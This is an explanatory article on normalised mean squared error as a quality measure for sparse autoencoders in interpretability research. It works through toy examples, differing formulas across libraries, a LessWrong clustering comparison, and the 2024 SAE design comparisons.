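# Normalised MSE as a quality measure for sparse autoencoders: how it works, why it is used, and what it misses

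## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It approximates each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Normalised mean squared error (normalised MSE) is the usual measure of how closely the sum matches the original state. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the sum is no better than predicting the average state every time.

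SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. A year later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on the activity of GPT-4, one of the largest models of the time.

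### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At any stage in the stack, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often take activation vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

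Interpreting such a vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in these models rarely seem to correspond to one clean property of the text, and that many respond to several unrelated properties. The paper explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a neuron, and that the model represents more features than the space has dimensions.

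Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the resulting picture as a sum:

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the $n$-dimensional activation vector and $x_0$ is a fixed offset. Each $d_i$ is a feature direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the nonnegative strength of that feature on this input. The number of directions, $M$, is much larger than $n$, but almost all the strengths are zero on any one input.

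In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A large space therefore has room for very many features if some overlap is tolerable. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active too. If features are rarely active, they are seldom active together, and the interference stays small.

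Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear which of these findings generalise to real models.

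A smaller case will serve for the arithmetic below. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of a network that must represent three colours in two dimensions. Let the directions for red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
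- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one colour is present, the vector gives its strength exactly. Equal amounts of all three colours add up to (0, 0), which is also the vector for no colour, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the vector alone.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An SAE attempts to undo the superposition. It has one unit, called a latent, for each direction it can use, and it works in two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires on a given activation vector. The decoder then multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction and adds up the results:

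$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

$W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{dec}$, called the decoder directions, form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. In the original design it is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

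Take the colour example and suppose that training has gone as well as it could: the SAE has three latents, and its decoder directions are exactly red, green and blue. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with all offsets at zero. The input contains red at strength 2 and green at strength 1, so the activation vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder multiplies this vector with each direction, entry by entry, and sums:

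| Latent | Raw value | After ReLU | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the red latent fires. The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0), which differs from the original by (0, 0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences, here 0.75. Interference caused all of this error. The red and green directions have a negative dot product, so red reduced the green latent to zero and green weakened the red latent. When the input is only red at strength 2, the same SAE returns (2, 0) and the error is zero.

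Training adjusts the weights over a large body of text to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error just computed. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss on the colour input is 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.90. The penalty is needed because an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that, without pressure towards sparsity, it could reproduce its input without separating anything. For a dictionary of a given size, a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy, so a reconstruction error means little until one knows how many latents the SAE used to reach it.

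That number is L0, the average count of latents with a value above zero on a token. Researchers want to keep it low, but it changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The original design penalises the sum of the values instead (the L1 penalty). This penalty causes shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to underestimate how strongly features are present even when a perfect reconstruction is possible. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain this with an example in which a single latent should have the value 1 and $\lambda$ is also 1. The loss is $(1 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 0.5$, half the correct value.

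Training could also reduce the penalty without making the latents any sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty but leave the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1.

### Width, dead latents and the main variants

The width of an SAE is its number of latents. The experimenter chooses it, and it is normally much larger than the dimension of the activation. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, reports that a layer of 512 neurons in the single-layer model yielded more than 4,000 features. L0 is much smaller than the width. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on the language model GPT-2 Small and let 16, 32 or 64 of them fire per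 token on average.

An SAE can have fewer usable latents than its nominal width suggests, because some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead, which made reconstruction substantially worse. They reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. For comparison, they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

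Most later designs change how the SAE settles which latents fire. Six of them recur in the comparisons of reconstruction error:

- ReLU SAEs are the original design, with the L1 penalty described above.
- Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the first computation, which removes most of the shrinkage.
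- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled up, keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. L0 is then fixed in advance and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann and colleagues, apply the same limit across a batch of tokens, so that the average is $k$ but one token may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, give every latent its own learned threshold. A value below the threshold becomes zero, a value above it passes unchanged, and the penalty counts active latents directly.
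- Matryoshka SAEs, the subject of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nest several dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. The first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full width.

### The missing answer key

A latent is a part of the SAE, and a feature is something in the model under study. The word "latent" is deliberately neutral about whether the two match. For a language model, nobody has a list of features to check latents against. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the lack of such a list as the reason researchers train SAEs on stand-in measures such as sparsity and reconstruction error.

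Even the term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, properties that people understand, would exclude any that a model has discovered but people have not. They tentatively chose the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but nobody can check this for a model of ordinary size. Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle on a plane, though they note that this interpretation is contested.

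An SAE's width, meaning its number of latents, does not help in counting features. Shi and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, came with a warning that many of its latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

The colour example shows how reconstruction error can mislead when the true features are unknown. Suppose we add a fourth latent to the SAE, with a decoder direction that points exactly along (1.5, 0.87), and allow only the largest latent to fire, as in a TopK SAE with $k$ = 1. The new latent's raw value is 1.73, the length of the vector, which is larger than the red latent's 1.5, so the new latent fires instead. The squared error on this input falls from 0.75 to zero while the number of active latents stays at one, so the SAE appears to have improved with no loss of sparsity.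 But the new latent represents neither red nor green. If the model treated their mixture, orange, as a unit, the latent would be a discovery. In this example the model does not, and we know that only because we constructed the activation from red and green.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) contains a short proof of a related point for the simpler case of a linear autoencoder without a sparsity rule.

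Rotating all the decoder directions together within the space they span, and the encoder with them, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but makes each latent respond to a different mixture of properties. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* concludes, good reconstruction does not imply that information sits in individual latents. The preference for few active latents is supposed to determine which of these equivalent dictionaries an SAE learns, but the orange latent satisfies that preference too.

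Researchers can avoid this problem by using synthetic data, where they choose the directions, generate activations from them and compare what the SAE learned with those directions. They can't make this comparison for real models. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) lists what they measure instead: reconstruction, how well latents detect labelled properties, and steering, which means changing a latent's value and observing the effect on the model's output. These are all proxies. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a sparse and plausible decomposition of an activation need not be the one the model's computation relies on.

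Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful for understanding or modifying a model even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be partly false. On this view, a sparse autoencoder doesn't have to recover a true list of features, but researchers then need to measure interpretability and usefulness, which is slower and more open to dispute than measuring reconstruction error.

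The case for using reconstruction error as a stand-in for quality is partly empirical. Karvonen and colleagues criticise relying on it, but accept that minimising error at a given sparsity does produce interpretable latents. Reconstruction error is also easy to compute, since it requires only the activations and their reconstructions, not labels or human judges. Gao and colleagues report it throughout their work, but state that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

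## How normalised MSE is computed, and why papers' figures differ

In the colour example, the squared error of 0.75 is a quarter of the activation's squared length, which is 3. If the model represented the same colours with numbers ten times larger, the SAE would return (15, 0) for (15, 8.7). The squared error would be 75, although the SAE would have lost the same information.

### Raw error and the scale of activations

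The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of this quantity over $N$ tokens:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2$$

Multiplying all activations and reconstructions by $\alpha$ multiplies the MSE by $\alpha^2$. This matters because activations differ a good deal in length. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on how input size affects SAE training, finds that the average and spread of activation lengths in GPT-2 Small change from layer to layer, with longer vectors in the deeper layers. It shows similar differences in the newer models LLaMA-2 and Gemma. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives its artificial activations an average length of 28 to match layer 10 of the language model Pythia-160M. A squared error of 40 would be about 5% of the typical squared length there, but more than ten times the typical squared length in the colour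 example.

Figures also differ because some programs sum the squared differences over the dimensions of each vector, as in the formula above, while many others average them. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, averaging gives a figure 768 times smaller for the same SAE.

For these reasons many papers report a ratio instead. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on an image classifier and subtracted the mean from the activations without rescaling them. The raw error therefore depended on the activations' scale, and Sharma chose explained variance as the main measure of reconstruction. The SAE's explained variance was 0.9978, which corresponds to a normalised MSE of 0.0022.

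### The share of variance left unexplained

Normalised MSE divides the SAE's error by the error of a very simple rival, one that returns the same vector for every token. The best vector for this purpose is the mean activation, $\mu$. To see why, let the rival return any fixed vector $c$. Its average error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - c \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu - c \rVert^2$$

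The first part does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c = \mu$. What remains is the total variance of the activations, meaning the sum of the variances of all their dimensions. Normalised MSE is therefore

$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Gao and colleagues report their errors in this form. Scaling the activations by $\alpha$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $\alpha^2$, so the ratio doesn't change.

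An SAE whose latents never fire and whose decoder offset equals the mean scores exactly 1. An SAE can score above 1 if its reconstructions are worse than the mean. If the latents never fire and the offset is zero, the SAE always returns the zero vector, and its score is 1 plus the ratio of the mean's squared length to the variance.

This ratio is also called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Explained variance is one minus the ratio, so a normalised MSE of 0.1 corresponds to an explained variance of 0.9, or 90%. Statisticians call explained variance $R^2$, the coefficient of determination. They usually define it for predictions of a single number, and the SAE version replaces each squared difference with a squared distance between vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this vector form and label it $R^2$.

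Standard software libraries use the name "explained variance" for something slightly different. The formula in Lightning AI's *Explained Variance*, the documentation of a Python function for scoring predictions, is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(y - \hat{y})}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the target and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. The numerator is the variance of the error and not its mean square, so an error that is identical on every token has no effect on the result. An SAE that added (3, 0) to every activation would have an explained variance of 1 by this formula, even though no reconstruction was correct. In a trained SAE the gap is usually small. The decoder offset can absorb any constant error, and minimising the squared error pushes it to do so. The gap can reopen when researchers test an SAE on text unlike its training data, because the average activation may then have moved.

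### Four activations, four scores

Researchers also differ in how they combine errors across tokens and dimensions, and this can change the result much more. For example, suppose an SAE reconstructs four activations, (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose mean is (0, 0). Its squared error is 4 on each of the two long activations (3 in the first dimension and 1 in the second) and 0.5 on each of the two short ones (all in the second dimension). Errors on opposite activations point in opposite directions, so they average to zero and the libraries' formula agrees with $R^2$ in each dimension.

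| Formula | Calculation | Score | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of sums | (4 + 4 + 0.5 + 0.5) / (100 + 100 + 1 + 1) | 0.045 | 95.5% |
| Mean of per-token ratios | (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 | 0.27 | 73% |
| Average over dimensions | (6/200 + 3/2) / 2 | 0.765 | 23.5% |
| Division by squared norm, after a shift of (0, 20) | 9 / (500 + 500 + 441 + 361) | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The first row uses the definition given above, which divides the total error by the total squared distance from the mean. The long activations contribute 8 of the 9 units in the numerator and 200 of the 202 in the denominator, so they almost completely determine the score.

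The second row divides each token's error by that token's own squared distance from the mean and averages the four results. Each token has the same weight, so the large relative errors on the short activations (half of their squared length is lost) raise the score sixfold. The result is no longer a fraction of the variance. It is also unstable for tokens very close to the mean, because the denominator is near zero and a tiny error produces a huge ratio. Averaging over batches can have a similar effect. A program that processed the two long activations in one batch and the two short ones in another, computed a ratio of sums for each batch, and averaged the two ratios would also get 0.27.

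The third row computes a separate score for each dimension and averages them. The SAE's error is 6 units against 200 in the first dimension and 3 against 2 in the second, where it does worse than predicting the mean. The second dimension gets half the weight in the final score although it holds only 1% of the variance. A researcher who calls a standard library function with its default settings gets this kind of score. TorchMetrics' *Explained Variance*, another edition of the documentation mentioned above, lists a uniform average over dimensions as the default and a variance-weighted average as an option. Weighting by variance would bring the example back to 0.045.

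A dimension that never changes also causes a problem because its variance is zero. According to the documentation for a similar function in scikit-learn, *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score*, the score is then not finite, and by default the function replaces it with 1 if the prediction was perfect and 0 if it was not.

The average over dimensions also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the four activations and their reconstructions by 45 degrees gives each dimension 101 units of variance and lowers the average from 0.765 to 0.045. The ratio of sums stays the same, because it uses only distances between vectors, which rotation does not change. Under the superposition hypothesis, a measure that does not depend on the axes is the more natural choice.

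The formula in the last row divides by the activation's squared norm (its squared length) without subtracting the mean. This makes no difference for the original four activations, because their mean is zero. Adding (0, 20) to every activation and every reconstruction leaves the errors and the variance unchanged, so the ratio of sums is still 0.045. But the squared lengths now add up to 1,802, and the last row's score drops to 0.005. The score is lower only because of the added constant, which the SAE could reproduce with one fixed offset.

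### The per-token average in SAELens and SAEBench

These differences caused a mistake in a comparison that Heimersheim, a research scientist at Apollo Research, posted on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to know whether the high explained variance of SAEs was evidence that activations consist of sparse features. For comparison, he used K-means clustering, which groups activations around a fixed number of centres and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. This is close to what a TopK SAE could do with a single active latent. He fitted 4,096 or 16,384 centres to activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, and compared the results with published scores for SAEs trained on the same layers.

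At first, he found that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents per token could match it. But he had computed a ratio of sums for his clusters, while the published SAE scores were averages of per-token ratios. He identified the second formula as the one used in SAELens, a software library for training and analysing SAEs, and in SAEBench, the test suite from Karvonen and colleagues. When he used one formula for everything, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, comparable to the original ReLU SAEs but less than the better designs, which often exceeded 90%. He said the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs, and described the work as a weekend experiment that he had not checked as carefully as he would a full post.

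Heimersheim had also forgotten to subtract the mean, and his logs give the figures before and after he corrected this:

| Layer | Centres | Explained variance, mean not subtracted | Explained variance, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.8887 | 0.8568 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.9020 | 0.8740 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.8044 | 0.7197 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.8261 | 0.7509 |

He considered this the smaller of the two errors, and it changes explained variance only modestly. The relative change in normalised MSE is larger. At layer 4 with 4,096 centres, normalised MSE rises by 43%, from 0.196 to 0.280. The increase is almost identical with 16,384 centres, as expected if only the denominator had changed. This implies that the mean activation accounts for about 30% of the average squared length at layer 4 and about 22% at layer 3. Papers that divide by the squared norm would report correspondingly lower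 errors on these layers.

Heimersheim plotted the ratio of sums and the mean of per-token ratios for a set of SAEs and found them roughly proportional within a layer, though the ratio between them differed between layers 3 and 4. He concluded that the choice of formula makes little difference when comparing SAEs, as long as the researcher uses the same one throughout. That holds when the SAEs' errors are distributed similarly across tokens, but otherwise the two formulas can rank SAEs differently. In the four-activation example, one SAE might have squared errors of 4, 4, 0.1 and 0.1, and another 3, 3, 0.9 and 0.9. The ratio of sums is slightly lower for the second SAE (0.039 against 0.041), but the mean of per-token ratios is much lower for the first (0.07 against 0.465).

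Heimersheim said he was in touch with SAEBench's developers about replacing the formula or offering both. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built as an extension of SAELens, defines explained variance using the ratio of sums. An explained-variance figure from either tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced it.

### Rescaling the activations before training

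Some researchers transform the activations before the SAE receives them, and compute the error on the transformed vectors. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries from every entry, then scale the vector to length 1. This mean is a single number for each token, unlike $\mu$ in the denominator of normalised MSE, which is a vector averaged over tokens.

For example, the vector (10, 4, 1) has an average entry of 5, so the first step gives (5, −1, −4). That vector has a length of about 6.5, so the second step gives roughly (0.77, −0.15, −0.62). The vector (20, 8, 2) gives the same result. Preprocessing removes each activation's average entry and its length, so the SAE does not have to reconstruct either.

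GPT-2 performs nearly the same operation. Each of its layers subtracts the average entry and rescales the vector before using it, a step called layer normalisation, so for GPT-2 the preprocessing discards little that later layers could have used. Llama models rescale without subtracting the average, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, still applied the recipe from Gao and colleagues to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to make training stable. They had a particular reason to want inputs of similar size, because their SAE reconstructs activations from several layers with one dictionary.

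Preprocessing affects the score even if the formula stays the same. Once every vector has length 1, an error of a given relative size counts equally on every token, so a ratio of sums behaves more like an average of per-token ratios over the original vectors. A normalised MSE from Gao and colleagues is therefore not directly comparable with one from a paper that left the activations at their original lengths.

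### Dividing the training loss by the variance

Normalising a score after training changes only the number that a paper reports. Some training code also divides the squared error by the variance inside the loss, and this changes the SAE:

$$L(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(x)} + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

If the activations and latents both become $\alpha$ times larger, the normalised error does not change, but the L1 penalty becomes $\alpha$ times larger. Equivalently, multiplying the whole loss by the variance gives the ordinary loss with a penalty weight of $\lambda\,\text{Var}(x)$. Using one value of $\lambda$ for all layers therefore penalises layers with larger activations more strongly. With the ordinary loss, the penalty is relatively weaker for these layers, because the squared error grows by a factor of $\alpha^2$ and the penalty only by $\alpha$.

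A single latent shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the input lies along the latent's decoder direction with length $a$. The ordinary loss, $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, has its minimum at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Dividing the squared error by a variance $V$ moves the minimum to $f = a - \lambda V/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and both $a$ and $V$ are 1, both losses give $f = 0.95$, a shrinkage of 5%. If the activations are multiplied by 10, $a$ becomes 10 and $V$ becomes 100. The ordinary loss then gives $f = 9.95$, a shrinkage of 0.5%, while the normalised loss gives $f = 5$, half the correct value.

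One remedy is to use the unsquared error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$, without dividing by the variance. Both terms then grow by a factor of $\alpha$, so the balance between them stays the same at every scale, though the learning rate may need adjusting. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* instead limits each latent's value to the range from 0 to 1, lets the decoder directions vary in length, and rescales the loss using the average input length at each layer. In its experiments on GPT-2, the sizes of the latents no longer rose with the lengths of the inputs, but reconstruction error was slightly higher and training was slower. TopK SAEs avoid the problem because they need no sparsity penalty.

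Two researchers can use the same architecture, $\lambda$ and evaluation formula and still publish different normalised MSEs because one of them normalised the training loss and so trained a sparser SAE.

### Outliers, and comparisons across layers and models

Dividing by the variance removes the effect of the data's overall scale, but not the effect of differences in scale between tokens or between dimensions.

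Language models tend to produce such differences. In particular, the first token of a text often has an activation many times longer than the rest, and researchers call the extreme values involved massive activations. As an invented example, suppose each text has 128 tokens. The first activation has length 50 and is the same in every text, while the other 127 have length 1, average to zero and lie at right angles to it. An SAE could use one latent to reconstruct the first activation perfectly and return the zero vector for the rest. Its normalised MSE would be about 0.05, so it would appear to explain 95% of the variance while reconstructing nothing in 127 of the 128 tokens. The mean of per-token ratios would be about 0.86 and would make the failure obvious, which is a reason to report it alongside the ratio of sums. Researchers can also exclude the first token, or scale all activations to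 the same length, as Gao and colleagues do.

If researchers keep the first token, its influence depends on the length of the passages they use. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, Heimersheim and SAEBench used 128, and the Llama experiments described above used 512. First tokens make up 1.6% of the data in passages of 64 and 0.2% in passages of 512, so the same outlier would have about eight times as much weight in the shorter passages before any rescaling.

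High-variance dimensions have a similar effect. In the four-activation example, an SAE that reconstructed the first dimension perfectly and ignored the second would have a normalised MSE of 0.01. Normalising each dimension separately and then averaging gives 0.5, which reveals the loss, but this figure depends on the choice of axes, as described above, and can give too much weight to a dimension that contains only noise. No formula can determine which dimensions should get the most weight, because that depends on how the model uses them.

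The denominator also depends on the dataset. In the original four-activation example, the SAE's normalised MSE is 8/200, or 0.04, on the two long activations alone and 1/2 on the two short ones. Activations from very similar texts may lie close to their mean, in which case an error that would be negligible on varied text becomes a large share of the variance.

Heimersheim's clustering results show how much the layer alone can matter. He applied the same method, with 4,096 centres, to the same text at two neighbouring layers of one model. The normalised MSE was 0.14 at layer 3 and 0.28 at layer 4. If a paper reported those figures for SAEs at different layers, a reader might conclude that one SAE was twice as good as the other, when the whole difference could come from the activations.

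Normalised MSE is also hard to compare between models. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's design and found that, with 32 active latents, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error. A higher normalised MSE on a larger model may therefore reflect a harder task rather than a worse training method. Even on one model and one layer, they consider it unfair to compare the MSE of SAEs of different widths, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. The score is best suited to comparing SAEs of the same width and L0, trained on the same layer and evaluated on the same tokens with the same preprocessing and formula.

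## Why reconstruction error became the default score

In 2024, SAE designers wanted to compare SAEs of the same width and L0 on the same layer. They were proposing new rules for which latents fire, and they needed a score to judge whether a new rule worked better than an old one. Their training code already computed one, the reconstruction error.

### A by-product of training

Researchers can often judge a machine-learning method by its test loss, the value of the training objective on data held back from training. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for SAEs in 2023 but reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". The full training loss of a ReLU SAE is a poor candidate because it includes the L1 penalty, so changing the weight $\lambda$ changes the loss even if the SAE stays the same. Researchers therefore reported the reconstruction error separately from L0,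 which the penalty is meant to reduce.

TopK SAEs made this simpler still, because their loss has no sparsity penalty. Apart from the small term that Gao and colleagues add for dead latents, the training loss is normalised MSE multiplied by a constant.

Bricken and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to train on squared error. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, and this loss can favour neurons that mix features. Their example is a network with a single neuron that either fires or does not. The input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each requires a different prediction.

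| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the network predicts A with certainty when A occurs, but otherwise spreads its prediction over three options. In the second, it always splits its prediction between two. Cross-entropy is lower for the neuron that mixes A and B, but squared error, calculated here for the same predictions, is equal in both cases. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training an SAE on squared error avoids this pressure towards mixing. Mixed latents can still form, as the orange latent in the colour example showed.

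Reconstruction error is also much easier to measure than interpretability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million unlabelled activation vectors, and each run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. To score a latent's interpretability, they ran it on 50,000 text fragments and selected the 20 that activated it most strongly. They showed five of these to GPT-4 and asked it to explain what the latent responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's values on ten other fragments. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They did this for 150 latents per method.

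Human judgement is slower still. For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 ratings from five people, covering five latents from each of 81 SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. They measured reconstruction on about two million tokens, and an average over that many tokens can reveal small differences between designs that five ratings per SAE could not.

### The first results in 2023

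Neither of the 2023 papers presented low error as its main result. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to show that latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. They put reconstruction in an appendix, where they plotted the share of variance unexplained against the average number of active latents (L0). The curve was smooth as they varied the sparsity penalty, with no bend that would indicate a natural number of features per token. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct, though they wanted many more experiments to confirm it. If no value of L0 stands out, a fair comparison between designs has to cover a range of values, and later papers plotted whole curves.

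Cunningham and colleagues concluded from the nonzero reconstruction error that their dictionaries had not captured all the information in the activations. They confirmed this by replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. In other words, the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

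They also found that latents were about equally interpretable in dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer latents than the activation had dimensions, but that larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better. This is a reasonable argument for using reconstruction error to choose between SAEs, provided that someone has checked that their latents are similarly interpretable.

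Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each latent fires, they can interpret its effect on later computation, and the latents together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They measured the third condition with the language model's own loss rather than the distance between vectors. They decided against more powerful algorithms for finding sparse decompositions, partly because these ran poorly on very large datasets. Another reason was that these algorithms might recover features the model itself could not access, so one with lower error could have described the model less accurately.

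### The 2024 contest over the frontier

Four papers published between April and December 2024 each argued for a design by plotting fidelity against L0. The lowest reconstruction error reached at each L0 forms a curve called the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. A design is judged better if its curve lies below the others.

| Design | Language models | Main fidelity measure | Claimed gain | Check on interpretability |
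|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Loss recovered | Half the L0 of ReLU SAEs at equal fidelity, at many sites | Human ratings: at least comparable to ReLU |
| TopK | GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 | Normalised MSE | Lower error than ReLU, similar to Gated | Automated explanations: better recall than ReLU |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | Rise in the model's loss | Better than Gated, equal to TopK or slightly better | Human ratings: similar to Gated and TopK |
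| BatchTopK | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Normalised MSE | Lower error than TopK and JumpReLU | None |

Only two of the four papers used normalised MSE as a main measure. The other two substituted the SAE's reconstruction into the language model and measured how much worse its predictions became. Loss recovered expresses this on a scale from 0 to 100%, where 0% is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros. The JumpReLU paper used normalised MSE as a secondary measure. All four still described their results in terms of reconstruction.

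The largest stated gain came from Gated SAEs. Because training them takes up to 50% more computation, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the competing ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still needed only half as many active latents at many of the sites tested. The researchers then froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and corrected only the sizes of its latents' values. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the improvement came from better directions. That is encouraging because correcting sizes alone would have lowered the error without giving researchers new latents to interpret. However, the researchers noted that ReLU SAEs have many weakly active latents, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, and that pruning these after training might have narrowed the gap.

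They then asked people to rate the interpretability of latents from both designs without knowing which was which. The raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, answering "No" (scored as 0), "Maybe" (1) or "Yes" (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable, but not that they were definitely better. The twofold improvement in sparsity had produced at most a small improvement in interpretability.

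The JumpReLU paper reported a similar pattern with smaller gains. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B and called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over existing methods. Human raters scored JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs similarly. The researchers also had the language model Gemini Flash explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their values. JumpReLU's average score was slightly higher than Gated's, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs.

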